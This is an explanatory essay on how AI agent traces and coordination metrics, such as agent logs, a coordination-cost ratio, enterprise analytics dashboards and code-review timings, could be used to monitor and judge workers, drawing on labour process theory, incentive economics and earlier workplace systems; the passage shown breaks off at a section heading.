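# How AI coordination metrics become tools for monitoring and controlling workers

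## What do AI agents record about the people who work with them?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools such as a code editor or a company database. As it works, it records each step in a trace, which includes the requests and corrections of the people working with it. Companies use these traces to compute process-level metrics, which measure how the work went (time, retries, handoffs, cost) rather than what it produced. AI coordination metrics are process-level metrics that a company collects to manage how tasks pass between people and agents.

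Employers collect these metrics for mundane reasons. Agents cost money to run, they often fail without leaving anything to inspect, and somebody has to decide which jobs to give them. But the trace of an agent's work also documents the person who gave the instructions, noticed the mistakes and asked again. An employer that keeps traces to run its agents therefore has a fairly intimate account of how its staff work, whether it wanted one or not. Much of the argument about these metrics concerns what employers do with that account.

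*Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a senior and a junior software engineer who use the same coding agent on the same kind of bug. The senior engineer gets an acceptable fix in two or three requests, while the junior engineer averages nine, with three aborted attempts. The pair is an illustration, and the paper reports no measurements of two such people. If both engineers fix the same number of bugs, a count of fixes would not distinguish them, but the trace of their work with the agent would. The trace also offers possible explanations for the difference, such as giving the agent too much of the code at once, skipping the planning step, or trying again without adding new information. Hou and colleagues want to use the difference for coaching, but nothing in the data would stop a manager from using it to rank engineers.

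### The record, field by field

The paper proposes a standard record for this kind of work, with five layers assembled from two sources. The gateway relays an agent's requests to an AI model, and the transcript is the log that the agent writes to disk during a session. A session is one continuous run of the agent. A task is whatever the developer wants done, such as fixing a bug, and may take several sessions.

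| Layer | Fields | About the agent | About the person, once the record has an owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and session | Session identifier; developer identifier; agent tool | Which tool ran, and in which session | Who used it, and how often |
| Task context | Task identifier; task type; project | What kind of job it received | What the person was working on |
| Routing | Sign-in mode; routing policy; model requested; model that answered; list of fallbacks | Which model did the work, and under which rule | Very little, apart from any choice of model |
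| Execution | Time of request; tokens in and out; status; retry number; stage and type of action; cost | Speed, failures, spending | Working hours, prompting habits, cost to the employer |
| Outcome | Link to the result; type of outcome | Whether the run produced anything usable | Whether the person's work ended in an accepted change |

(Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the usual unit of billing.)

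The paper's sample values show how detailed the records are. A request for a bug fix in a project called "payments-api" goes out at 09:14 on 12 May 2026. It sends 9,812 tokens, receives 1,204, is logged as retry number 2, hits a rate limit and costs about four cents. A working day with an agent can generate hundreds of entries like this.

Only one of the nineteen fields, the developer identifier, refers directly to a person. It is optional, and the schema stores it as a hash, a code that a program computes from a name or an address. The hash hides the name from outsiders, but an employer that knows the method can usually identify the developer by hashing its own staff list and comparing the results, unless the calculation includes a secret that management does not hold. Leaving the field blank may not do much to hide the developer's identity either, because the transcript is stored on the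 developer's own machine.

Once the identifier is there, most of the other fields change their meaning. The execution layer changes most, and the routing layer least, because routing mainly reflects company settings and the provider's availability. In the execution layer, for example, a retry can result from the provider's rate limit, a malformed command from the agent, or a vague request from the person. The status field can identify rate limits, but no field in the schema cleanly separates agent error from an unclear instruction, so the cause of a high retry count remains ambiguous.

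### Why finished work is not enough

Hou and colleagues make a good argument that measuring only results, and not the trace, cannot work for managing agents. Datasets on coding agents come from what the agents leave behind: saved changes to the code, proposed changes that others have reviewed, and tests that pass. A session that ends without any of these leaves nothing to collect.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent hits a rate limit, sends a malformed command, falls back to a cheaper model, receives a wrong patch, attempts several repairs and stops. The company has paid for all of this, but none of it appears in the outputs. Collecting more outputs does not help, because the sample still excludes the failures, a problem statisticians call survivorship bias. Billing data do not solve the problem either, because a request that uses 10,000 tokens might be a successful rewrite, a loop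 of failed attempts or something that a company policy blocked.

The authors built a program called Agent Token Manager to find out whether the missing information could be recovered. It runs on the developer's machine and joins the gateway's records to the transcripts without sending the text of the prompts to an outside collector. They ran it for 93 days on four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw) across 23 projects. It logged 51 sessions, 6,775 requests from the transcripts and $552 of spending. Sessions averaged 107 turns and ranged from 1 to 526.

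The gateway recorded 91 of those requests. The other 6,684, or 98.7% of the total, went through subscription sign-ins, which bypass the gateway. In a separate controlled run of 60 requests, the gateway substituted a MiniMax model for a Claude model. The gateway listed the MiniMax model, but the transcript still listed the Claude one.

This is one small deployment by one group, which the authors call a design probe. They have not measured how often their matching method makes mistakes or shown that the deployment improved anybody's work. The 98.7% figure reflects their own sign-in habits and may be quite different elsewhere. The result still matters for workers because the source that an employer can most easily monitor centrally was nearly empty, while the full data was in files on developers' machines that contained their prompts, file paths and source code. A company that wants complete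 data on its agents therefore has a reason to collect these more personal files.

The outcome layer is also incomplete, because neither source records whether a session led to an accepted change. Someone has to link the two afterwards, and the change may arrive hours later or never. Until it arrives, an abandoned session looks the same as an unfinished one. The proposed remedy is to label a session abandoned after a time limit. This is reasonable for accounting, but an engineer who puts a hard problem aside for a few days could be recorded as having given up.

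### From a cost ratio to a named reviewer

The five-layer record describes single requests and sessions. Coordination metrics sit one level up and summarise how a whole group of people and agents spends its effort. Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, gives an unusually explicit one. The paper sets out a design for organisations made up largely of AI agents, in which a human sets the goals, takes part in major decisions and holds the shutdown switch. Each task logs its model and tool costs, elapsed time, retries, human minutes and incidents, among other things. From these comes a ratio:

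**coordination-cost ratio = (routing + handoff + review + supervision) ÷ productive work**

Each term in the ratio is a form of overhead. Routing is deciding who or what gets a task, handoff is passing it on, review is checking and approving work, and supervision is looking for faults across the system. Measuring this overhead is sensible because adding agents to a job does not always help, and a single agent is often better for simple or strictly sequential work. A company that never measures the overhead will not notice when it cancels out the gain from adding agents.

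Suppose that in one month a department spends $2,000 on routing, $6,000 on handoffs, $20,000 on review and $12,000 on supervision, against $80,000 on productive work. The ratio is (2 + 6 + 20 + 12) / 80 = 0.5, so the department spends 50 cents on coordination for every dollar it spends on productive work.

So far the ratio describes a system, but a manager who wants to lower it will look at the largest item, review, and want to know what makes up the 20. Suppose three people do the reviewing and their shares are 4, 5 and 11. The third reviewer now accounts for 11/80, or about 0.14, of a ratio of 0.5. If that person's reviews accounted for 5 instead of 11, the ratio would drop to 34/80, or 0.425. A measure of the department has become a target for one employee, even though every step of the arithmetic is correct.

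Splitting the cost by reviewer is an invented example that Zhu does not propose, but it would need no new data collection. The log in this design stores the actor, task and time for each event, and no agent can edit or delete an entry. The reviewer in Zhu's scheme is often software, in which case the split produces a statistic about software. If the reviewer is instead an overseer, meaning a person whose job is to check, approve or correct what agents do, the same query produces a statistic about an employee.

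The ratio does not show what makes up the 11. Perhaps the third reviewer gets the riskiest changes, or catches errors that the other two miss. The formula counts the resources used for reviewing but not the mistakes that reviewing prevents. Zhu partly compensates with two other measures, the share of important changes that had valid authority and evidence behind them and the number of bad outputs that follow from each earlier fault. Zhu also warns that metrics do not replace the quality of results, and that people or agents can game them by improving a number without doing more of what it is meant to measure. All of this is still a proposal, and Zhu has a prototype and some small tests but no figures from a working company.

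### What administrators can see today

Commercial dashboards are cruder than either of these designs, but companies can switch them on now. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise workspace analytics guide* (2026, last updated 17 September) describes the dashboard for the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations. The opening screen shows how many licences a company has bought and assigned, how many people have started using them and how many are active each week. It also shows the number of "power users", who are in the top 20% by number of messages and active in three or more tools. Computing this summary figure requires a message count for each person.

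Administrators can filter some views by group, such as a team, department or business unit. OpenAI recommends that each month they pick one lagging group and one healthy one, work out what separates them, try a single remedy such as a training session or a message from a manager, and compare the weeks before and after. Administrators can also export data on users and projects for a chosen week or month. For breakdowns that the dashboard does not offer, OpenAI advises combining the export with the company's internal systems. It does not list which systems, but a personnel database would be one of them.

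The content of conversations gets more protection. Task Insights, a feature that sorts usage into kinds of work, reports only aggregates and shows no individual prompts. It is on by default, but an administrator can turn it off. Raw logs are available through a separate channel, the Compliance API, which OpenAI reserves for legal, security and compliance work. Access to the two is separate, but the same employer decides who gets each permission. For the dashboard, OpenAI suggests a read-only role for, among others, department leads who are accountable for adoption, and in many companies department leads also have a say in appraisals.

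OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can comment on code, and OpenAI's *Governance* page describes an analytics service that returns people's replies and reactions to those comments and sorts the reactions into positive, negative and other. This is a reasonable way to measure Codex, since a comment that engineers keep rejecting is probably a bad one, but the same data also record what the engineers did. Workspace activity is also becoming easier to look up. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes a plugin that lets administrators ask about it in conversation, including follow-up questions, without moving between reports.

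GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service on which many companies store and review their code, has gone about it differently. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) announced, on 25 September, new timings in the usage reports for Copilot, its AI assistant. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that waits for someone's approval. The reports now divide the wait into three parts:

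- from ready for review to the first review
- from the first review to the final one
- from the final review to the merge, when the change joins the main code

For each part they give a median and a 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten pull requests get through.

The figures cover a repository (one project's store of code) on a given day and don't name anyone. Enterprise and organisation owners, billing managers and anyone with a specific viewing permission can see them. Although they appear in a report on the use of an AI product, they measure how long human review takes. GitHub counts only pull requests that one person opened and another reviewed, and it ignores reviews by Copilot and other bots.

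Leaving out names protects people more in a large repository than in a small one. If one colleague does nearly all the reviewing, the repository's median is in effect that colleague's median. If only one pull request qualifies on a given day, the median and the 90th percentile are both that pull request's value, and everyone on the team can identify the pull request.

### What the numbers are for

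These records can be kept in good faith. GitHub says its reason is to find the cause of delays. A change may be waiting for review, going back and forth between reviewers, or sitting approved but unmerged, and each delay has a different fix. A team that knows only the total wait has to guess the cause, and may well guess wrong.

Cost is the other big reason, and a crude measure of it can mislead badly. In another illustration from Hou and colleagues, a team sends its larger tasks to a cheaper provider and the price per request falls by 60%, but two weeks later its total spending has gone up. Nobody can see why, because the team's gateway doesn't record retries or which tasks ended in an accepted patch. OpenAI's *How to manage AI investments in the agentic era* (2026) similarly advises business leaders to look at useful work per dollar, since the price of tokens alone does not show whether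 AI is creating value. OpenAI has an interest in that framing because it sells the tokens, but the reasoning holds up.

Training is the use that most needs data on individuals. A coach who knows only that a department has a high retry rate has almost no idea whom to help or with what. OpenAI's *How to connect AI usage to business value* (2026) lists finding teams that need training and support, tracking cost, and tracking engineering results as uses of the same administrator's console. Helping the junior engineer who needs nine requests depends on a person seeing that number, or at least on software detecting it, which is a problem for any plan to keep only averages.

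Employers and vendors often try to resolve the issue by stating a limit on how the data will be used, such as "this data will not be used in performance reviews". Hou and colleagues explicitly ban using the metrics they propose to rank individuals. OpenAI sets a milder, narrower limit when it tells administrators to treat comparisons with other companies as a guide to where to investigate, "not to auto-judge performance".

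Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work or to discipline workers, tasks that human managers once did. A dashboard that helps a company choose between two AI models becomes a tool of algorithmic management once the company uses its figures to decide which reviewer gets fewer assignments.

The shift from one use to the other is an example of function creep, the spread of a system or its data to uses beyond the one that justified its introduction. It does not require sophisticated technology. Gilliom and Monahan (2013), in *Watching You Work*, describe a friend they call Anna, who usually reached the office at six in the morning, before any manager, and sent her boss an e-mail whose time stamp served as her clock-in. One day she was late, and a colleague sent the message for her. The boss checked the log of the building's parking garage, found that her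 car had come in forty-five minutes after the e-mail, and put her on probation. The garage system existed to let cars in, but the boss needed only a login and a reason to look in order to use it to check Anna's arrival time. This is a single anecdote, told only from Anna's side.

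## Why would an employer use coordination data to judge workers?

Anna's boss used a garage log to put her on probation, and two academic traditions try to explain why an employer would do this. Labour process theory, which grew out of Marxist sociology, studies how employers turn the working time they have bought into work done. Incentive theory, a branch of economics, studies how to pay people whose effort the payer cannot see. Under both theories, an employer has a reason to break a promise not to judge people by their work records, but the theories differ on who is likely to gain.

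### Buying time and getting work

When a company hires an engineer for a year, it does not know how much work it will get, unlike when it orders a tonne of steel. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, the 1974 book that revived this line of research, Braverman follows Marx in arguing that the employer buys "the power to labor over an agreed period of time". How much work gets done in that time depends on the worker's state of mind, the tools, the organisation of the job and the supervision.

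Early industrial employers tried to avoid the problem by buying finished work. They sent materials to families who made cloth or nails at home, or paid a subcontractor to run a gang of miners. This fixed the cost of each unit, but materials went missing, quality varied, and the employer could not change how people worked. Braverman argues that employers took direct control of the work largely to escape these limits.

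Managers would still have some work to do if they trusted every worker. Braverman accepts that even independent craftsmen in one building need somebody to order materials, set priorities and keep records of costs and wages. But an employer can use many of the same records to control the craftsmen.

Braverman's main example is Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor wanted managers to collect what workers knew about their trade, take over the planning, and prescribe each task, including the method and the time allowed. Braverman calls this transfer of planning the separation of conception from execution. For lathe work, for instance, Taylor counted twelve variables that a machinist had to judge, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. He studied them for 26 years, in at least 30,000 tests, and put the results into a slide rule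 that gave the best settings. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests instead of their own experience.

Under Taylor's system, Braverman writes, managers keep a "paper replica" of production, in which they plan, check and record every activity. An AI agent's trace is a similar record, but it is created automatically. Taylor had a man with a watch stand over a labourer, whereas a coding agent logs an engineer's requests as it carries them out. When the engineer explains why the agent's patch is wrong, the log can also record the kind of expertise that Taylor had to extract by experiment.

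The comparison is imperfect because Taylor left the machinist only the execution, which is the part an engineer usually hands to an agent while keeping the planning. Braverman's account would fit better if the company used the traces to write standard instructions that every engineer had to follow. It could then hire cheaper engineers, just as one of Taylor's stated aims was to staff the machine shop with cheaper workers.

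### Looser forms of control

Andrew Friedman's *Industry and Labour* (1977) distinguishes two ways that employers get work out of people. Direct control relies on supervision, threats and narrow tasks. Under responsible autonomy, managers give workers discretion and status and expect them to use both in the company's interest. Employers tend to offer autonomy to workers they cannot easily replace. Software engineers have mostly had responsible autonomy. A promise to keep traces out of performance reviews fits that arrangement well, and breaking it would be a step towards direct control.

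Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), described three systems of control that appeared one after another in American business and can coexist:

- **Simple control:** an owner or foreman gives orders in person and rewards or punishes at will.
- **Technical control:** machinery sets the task and the pace, as on an assembly line.
- **Bureaucratic control:** written rules, job grades and formal evaluations decide how people work and who gets promoted.

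Each system of control has to direct work, evaluate it and discipline people who fall short. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) notes that much research on algorithmic control builds on Edwards's idea of managerial control. Software that routes tasks between people and AI agents already directs work, and employers could use its traces to evaluate workers. A personnel department that added those traces to its appraisal forms would combine technical and bureaucratic control, possibly without needing new software.

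Michael Burawoy took a job as a machine operator in Chicago to find out why factory workers worked as hard as they did. The operators earned a bonus for output above a quota, and they treated this as a game called "making out". According to Burawoy's 1979 study, quoted in *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026), some were content with 125% of the quota, while others were in a foul mood below 140%, the ceiling everyone recognised. Cheon and Erickson explain that Burawoy thought neither coercion nor the extra money accounted for this dedication. The game relieved boredom and gave people the satisfaction of winning, and it also raised the company's profit. In a later interview, Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, Burawoy described the employer's task as winning people's consent to hard work rather than forcing it on them.

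Workers might welcome some measurement. An engineer may enjoy seeing their retry count fall, or being one of the "power users" on a company dashboard, and object only when these measures affect pay. By then the company will have months of data that its staff willingly helped produce.

### What the critics object to

Braverman deliberately left workers' opinions, organisations and activities out of his book. Jeremy Brecher, in a paper completed in 1977, objected that this separates the labour process from workers' actions. If managers design jobs partly in response to what workers do, the history of the labour process involves a struggle over power as well as declining skill. Workers who can strike, quit or quietly switch off a tool affect what an employer dares to do with a trace.

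Workers who resist need not reject all measurement, either. In *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace*, Edwards and Hodder (2022) treat resistance as an attempt to get a better exchange of effort for reward. (This is Paul Edwards, not the Richard Edwards of *Contested Terrain*.) On that view, an engineer might fight a retry count that leads to warnings but accept it if it led to a raise.

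A more basic objection is that employers want profit, and control is only one way to get it. *The rediscovery of the labour process* itself describes the employer's aim as a financial return, which may come from longer hours, new machinery, applied science or better organisation. A company that earns more by leaving its engineers alone has no reason to rank them. The technology does not determine which approach an employer takes, because the same trace can support Friedman's direct control in one firm and responsible autonomy in another. Labour process theory therefore explains why an employer might want to judge people by their traces, but not when doing so would be profitable.

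### What an extra signal is worth

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models a simple case in which an employer can see a worker's output but not their effort. A flat wage gives the worker no financial reason to try harder. Tying pay to output gives them one, but output depends on both effort and luck, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. The best contract is a compromise between motivating the worker and limiting their risk, and it leaves the employer and worker less to share than if the employer could see effort directly.

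Now suppose that both sides can also see some other signal, such as a supervisor's report. Holmström proved that the signal can improve the contract if, and only if, it carries information about effort that output does not already carry. This is the informativeness principle. In symbols, with a for effort, x for output and y for the signal, the signal is worthless when

**f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)**

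Here f is the probability of seeing output x together with signal y, given effort a. The equation splits f into two parts, and a appears only in h, alongside x, so once the employer knows x, y gives no further information about a. If no such split exists, some contract that uses y leaves both sides strictly better off, however noisy the signal is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* cites a standard textbook that describes the principle as one of the field's few general results.

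Coordination data could easily pass this test. The senior and junior engineers' request counts are informative in Holmström's sense if part of the difference between them reflects effort.

The employer can benefit without studying every trace. Holmström shows that splitting the signal into two categories, such as above or below a threshold, can capture part of its value. The employer can also save money by looking only after a bad result. For example, a manager might ignore the traces until a project runs late, then check who had an unusual number of retries. This would break a promise not to use the data as much as a weekly ranking would.

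A standard textbook example shows the size of the gain. Suppose output equals effort e plus random noise with a variance of 4, and effort costs the worker e²/2. Pay is a fixed sum plus b for each unit of output, so b measures the strength of the incentive. The worker has a risk aversion of 1, which means they value pay with variance v at v/2 less than certain pay with the same average.

The worker chooses the effort at which one more unit costs as much as it earns, so e = b. With V for the variance of the noise, the joint surplus (output minus the costs of effort and risk) is

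**b − b²/2 − b²V/2**

The surplus is largest when the incentive strength b is 1/(1 + V), which gives a surplus of 1/(2(1 + V)). With V = 4, the best incentive strength is 0.2 and the surplus is 0.10.

Next, the employer also gets a process signal from the trace, equal to effort plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The best combination weights each measure by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The combined variance is 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, and the same formulas give an incentive strength of 0.56 and a surplus of 0.28.

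| | Output only | Output and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the noise | 4 | 0.8 |
| Incentive strength, and effort | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Cost of effort to the worker | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Cost of risk to the worker | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Joint surplus | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The difference of about 0.18 is what the two sides together give up in each period that the employer keeps a promise not to use the signal. It is also the gain from breaking the promise. An employer that follows this calculation gives the trace four-fifths of the weight because it is the more precise measure. The reward for each unit of finished work then falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and pay depends mainly on how the work looks in the log.

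This gain depends on the assumed numbers. A variance of 1 makes the trace four times as precise as output, and real metrics may not come close to that. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that the gain also disappears if the worker doesn't mind risk. The best incentive strength is then 1, so the worker keeps the full value of any extra output, much as a subcontractor would, and the employer has no need to watch. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from more precise measurement can also fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. Holmström's principle shows that an informative signal has some value, but not how much, and a small gain may not cover the cost of using the signal.

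### Before and after the data exist

An employer usually makes the promise when it introduces the system. Keeping it is easy at that point, because the system has not yet produced any information about workers that the employer would have to ignore. The promise also helps the employer right away, because staff are more likely to accept the logging and write frankly to the agent if they believe no manager will use the logs against them.

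A year later, the company has the data on its servers and has already paid to collect them. In the example, the employer now gives up a share of 0.18 in every period it doesn't use them. The managers who made the promise may have meant it, but they or their successors now have an incentive to break it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when the employer announced it stops being best once others have acted on it.

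The 0.18 comes from future work, when people know that their traces count, because looking at old traces can't change how hard anyone worked. But an employer could still secretly use last year's records, for example to choose whom to promote or dismiss, where it wants to know about ability rather than effort. This use makes the promise harder to keep, and the worked example doesn't include it.

How the worker and employer divide the gain depends on how pay changes. In Holmström's model, they agree on the use of the signal before work starts, and both can come out ahead. That may not be true if the employer breaks a promise. In the example, suppose the worker's average pay under the old contract was 0.10, just enough to cover the costs of effort and risk. Under the new contract, those costs are 0.28. If the employer raises average pay to 0.28, the worker is no worse off and the employer's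 profit rises from 0.10 to 0.28. If average pay stays at 0.10 and the worker cannot leave, the worker loses 0.18 and the employer's profit rises to 0.46.

A labourer Taylor calls Schmidt agreed to load 47½ tons of iron a day and earned 60% more than other workers. Braverman reports that employers later cut such pay rates as far as the labour market allowed, until people who worked at Taylor's pace earned little or nothing above the going wage.

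The operators Burawoy studied capped their output at 140% because they expected higher output to bring a cut in the piece rate. A piece rate only motivates people if they trust the employer not to lower it once they show how fast they can work. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An engineer who has found a much faster way to work with an AI agent has a similar reason not to use that method in a tool that logs their work.

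Concern for its reputation can sometimes make a company keep its promises. Holmström observes in a footnote that firms use monitoring information that employment contracts rarely mention and workers often don't know about. Holmström suggests that firms stick to these unwritten terms because they care about their reputation in the labour market. The same concern could support a promise not to look at coordination data, but only if people can tell when the employer has broken it. An engineer who gets a disappointing review usually can't tell whether the manager checked the retry counts first.

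Suppose workers find out and start to doctor their traces, raising the variance of the process signal from 1 to 10. The gain from using the signal then shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.03. If honest traces were also saving the company 0.05 by showing where tasks got stuck, and doctored ones don't, the employer loses more than it gains by breaking its promise. An employer is therefore most likely to keep its promise where the data are very useful for coordination and workers would quickly notice any other use.

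### When an employer does better not to look

The worked example has one kind of effort, while most jobs have several. In the Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a move from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to models of employees with many tasks. The central paper, which Holmström wrote with Paul Milgrom in 1991, considers a worker who divides attention between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks draws attention away from the rest. If the neglected work matters enough, the best bonus may be zero, even when the measure is accurate.

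Suppose a reviewer spends ten hours a week on changes written by AI agents, five clearing the queue and five looking for subtle faults, and the value of the work is the product of those two numbers, 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for clearing changes then shifts the split to eight hours and two. If the pace per hour stays the same, the reviewer clears 60% more changes and the dashboard shows an improvement, but the value of the work falls to 8 × 2 = 16.

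This is a good reason not to judge an overseer by speed. GitHub's new timings measure how long a review takes, and Zhu's coordination-cost ratio counts the resources spent on review but not the mistakes review prevents. An employer that understands this would keep its promise out of self-interest, but one that sees only the shorter queue might break it and take a while to notice the damage. The argument also applies mainly to bonuses and other strong rewards, so it gives a manager much less reason to avoid occasionally checking the trace after something has gone wrong.

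Jacques Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) gives a different reason for an employer to stay ignorant. Suppose an employer threatens to dismiss anyone whose project fails. If it can easily investigate a failure, it will sometimes find that a capable worker was just unlucky, and will want to keep that person. Workers know this in advance, so the threat motivates them less. An employer that can't investigate has no reason to make exceptions, so workers may try harder to avoid failure.

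Crémer's argument offers workers little reassurance, because the employer benefits from not hearing their excuses. The argument also requires the employer to make it hard for itself to look at the data, since an employer that only promises not to look can change its mind when a good engineer's project fails. A company that has kept every trace for a year cannot easily do that.

### The case for using the records

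Employers judge workers whether or not they use coordination data. Without it, a manager has to rely on finished work and personal impressions, and impressions can favour people who speak up in meetings or sit nearby. Taylor similarly complained that employers judged a day's work from casual observation, or from experience that had "frequently grown hazy with age". A log made at the time at least gives the worker something specific to dispute.

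Records can also show that a worker was not at fault. Holmström gives the example of a repairman who looks after a machine that can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control. If the employer can find out what caused a failure, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was that part. The employer can also get the same effort for less money, because less of the repairman's pay depends on luck.

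An engineer might miss a deadline because the provider kept limiting an AI agent's requests. The status field in the trace would show the rate limits. Without it, the manager would see only the delay. A strict ban on using traces in appraisals would also exclude this evidence.

One solution is to let workers show managers their own traces when it helps them. But if everyone with a good explanation does so, managers may start to assume the worst about anyone who doesn't, and a voluntary exception can turn into pressure on everyone to disclose.

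In principle, better measurement can also reduce the risk that workers carry. If the employer in the worked example used the trace only to filter out luck and kept the incentive strength at 0.2, the cost of risk to the worker would fall from 0.08 to 0.016. But with a clearer view of effort, the employer maximises the surplus by strengthening the incentive to 0.56, and the cost of risk rises to 0.12. The fairness argument is strongest for an employer that deliberately keeps the incentive below that level.

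### Which explanation fits better?

Under both theories, an employer can have a reason to use the data without any malice. If incentive theory is the better guide, pay should rise with the extra effort, managers should use records that excuse workers as readily as records that incriminate them, and employers should avoid relying on the metrics where they miss important parts of the job. Labour process theory gives more reason to expect that employees will work harder for much the same pay and that management will accumulate more of their knowledge.

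The historical evidence is mixed. Holmström points to contracts with detailed provisions for strikes, accidents and natural disasters, and notes that firms do not usually hold managers responsible for events clearly outside their control. Taylor's rate cuts and Burawoy's ceiling fit labour process theory better, although economists can explain both as failures to keep a promise.

Incentive theory is the more useful guide to whether an employer would gain by breaking a promise, because it shows how that gain depends on the quality of the signal and on the tasks the signal misses. But it tends to take the worker's alternatives as given, and in practice these may decide who gets the gain. In the worked example, an engineer with another job offer can insist on average pay of 0.28 for the extra effort and risk, while one with no other options may have to do the same work for 0.10.

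## What happened with earlier coordination systems?

Employers kept records of how people coordinate their work long before AI agents produced them. Researchers have studied such records from several sources, including a drug company's online discussions, an office program for tracking promises, the electronic logs in American trucks and the scanners in Amazon's warehouses. Each system had an ordinary business or safety purpose, but managers differed considerably in how much they later used the records to judge people.

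### A discussion that managers could read

Shoshana Zuboff, then at Harvard Business School, spent years in workplaces that were adopting computers and described them in *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Zuboff coined the word "informating" to describe how the systems that carried out tasks there also produced information about how people did them. Burton-Jones, in *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, stresses that in Zuboff's account this can happen without anyone planning it.

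One of the workplaces was a pharmaceutical company Zuboff called DrugCorp. Its professional staff traded know-how with colleagues in other departments through a computer conference, a written discussion much like an internet forum. The readers were mostly other participants, and people wrote roughly as they talked, sharing half-formed ideas, asking for help and joking.

But the system stored conversations, and senior managers could read them too. When professional women set up a private conference about their careers, managers grew uneasy about it and members began to drop out. People who kept using the system wrote more guardedly. The system also constrained managers, according to *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a critical review of Zuboff's book. Without the nuances of face-to-face conversation, staff took every point a manager typed as policy or an order, so managers could no longer think aloud.

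A new group of readers was enough to cause all of this, without any change to the software. An engineer who types "no idea why this keeps failing" to an AI agent is in a similar position, because the sentence is harmless in that conversation but may look bad in an appraisal.

Zuboff thought that managers turn to monitoring when they feel their authority slipping. Burton-Jones quotes Zuboff's argument that this backfires, because the techniques meant to protect authority create suspicion and weaken it further. The review finds this explanation too psychological and criticizes the case studies for ignoring the companies' economic circumstances. A simpler explanation may be enough for the drug company, where managers could read the messages and the people writing them had to consider their careers.

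Software teams faced the same problem a few years later. *Cooperation and Control in Computer Supported Work* (Kling, 1991) discusses tools that store a team's design debates so that later developers can see why the team made its choices. If the project fails, the notes also show who rejected the option that now looks obvious. Kling suspected that professionals who liked the idea of "shared minds" would balk at software that also created "shared blame", and asked whether that would be irrational.

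### Labels for requests and promises

The Coordinator was a messaging program for personal computers, designed in the 1980s by a group that included Terry Winograd, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Fernando Flores. In ordinary e-mail, "could you look at the contract?" might be a request, a suggestion or a complaint. The Coordinator required the sender to specify which by choosing a message type from a short menu. The sender then wrote the text and entered any deadline. The recipient could promise to do the work, decline or make a counter-offer. After finishing the work, the recipient reported it, and the exchange closed when the requester declared themselves satisfied.

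The system was meant to track who had promised what to whom, and by when. The people in an exchange had the record of it, and neither side in the debate that followed describes a special view for supervisors, so any pressure could come from colleagues as well as bosses.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that the program's design carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who used it. The conference paper became a journal article in 1994.

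The argument starts from the claim that a remark's meaning depends partly on how the listener takes it, and that speaker and listener settle this as they talk. A computer therefore can't tell from the text alone whether a sentence is a promise. The Coordinator got around this by making people label their own sentences, so they had to describe what they were doing in the designers' terms. The labeling also left a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account. Suchman compared such systems to a bookkeeper's ledger of debts paid and outstanding.

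So it matters who drew up the labels. The sociologist Harvey Sacks had observed that American teenagers invented elaborate classifications of cars and drivers, and called themselves "hotrodders" where adults called them teenagers. Having their own category let them decide who belonged and how members should behave. Suchman pointed out that office workers already had subtle ways of asking, hinting and stalling, which the designers proposed to replace with a simpler scheme. In her account, the designers assumed that staff were careless about their commitments and needed correcting. The designers had also written that the program worked best where people were confident of their position and power, which to Suchman made it a tool for preserving the existing order.

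Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about bookkeeping. His grandfather ran a small business out of his pocket, putting in money from customers and taking out money for supplies. This worked well enough with an employee or two. As the business grew, he needed systematic records, and the tax authorities wanted them too. A company with 10,000 employees around the world can't run on memory and personal acquaintance, and if every office invented its own accounts, nobody could make a deal with anybody else. Shared categories restrict people, but they also allow kinds of cooperation that would otherwise be impossible.

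On this view, requests and promises resemble entries in an account. Winograd denied that the categories were meant as a full theory of human conversation. Programs need explicit categories, he argued, and the result should be judged by whether it helps people act. People can still see other things in a conversation, just as they can in a dance whose steps have been written down.

Winograd also conceded that explicit labels suit some settings better than others. They had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer, where people already filled in forms, than among researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that the people whose work the categories describe should help write them, and that it is dangerous to believe any such record captures everything that matters to those people.

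*Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman, 1995) replied that the usefulness of categories had never been the issue. It argued that a managerial point of view is not oppressive in itself, but presenting it as universal hides the other interests at stake. Even if The Coordinator made an organisation more effective, someone would still have to ask whose standard of effectiveness was being used.

Winograd has the better case on whether large organisations need shared records. But his bookkeeping story also supports Suchman. He mentions in passing that the grandfather, once he had employees, grew more careful about what they pocketed, and a ledger also helps an employer check for that.

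The question of who writes the categories also applies to AI agent traces. Researchers and vendors chose the labels "retry" and "power user", but an engineer might call a retry "checking" and describe a power user as someone who uses the tool too much.

Neither side offered much evidence of how the program affected its users. Suchman says the critique rests on the designers' writings, not on a study of use. Winograd, who helped design the product, gives no figures. The field reports Suchman cites describe users who adopted some features and ignored others. This was a mild form of resistance, possible because they could still get their work done without the labels.

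### Logs in the cab

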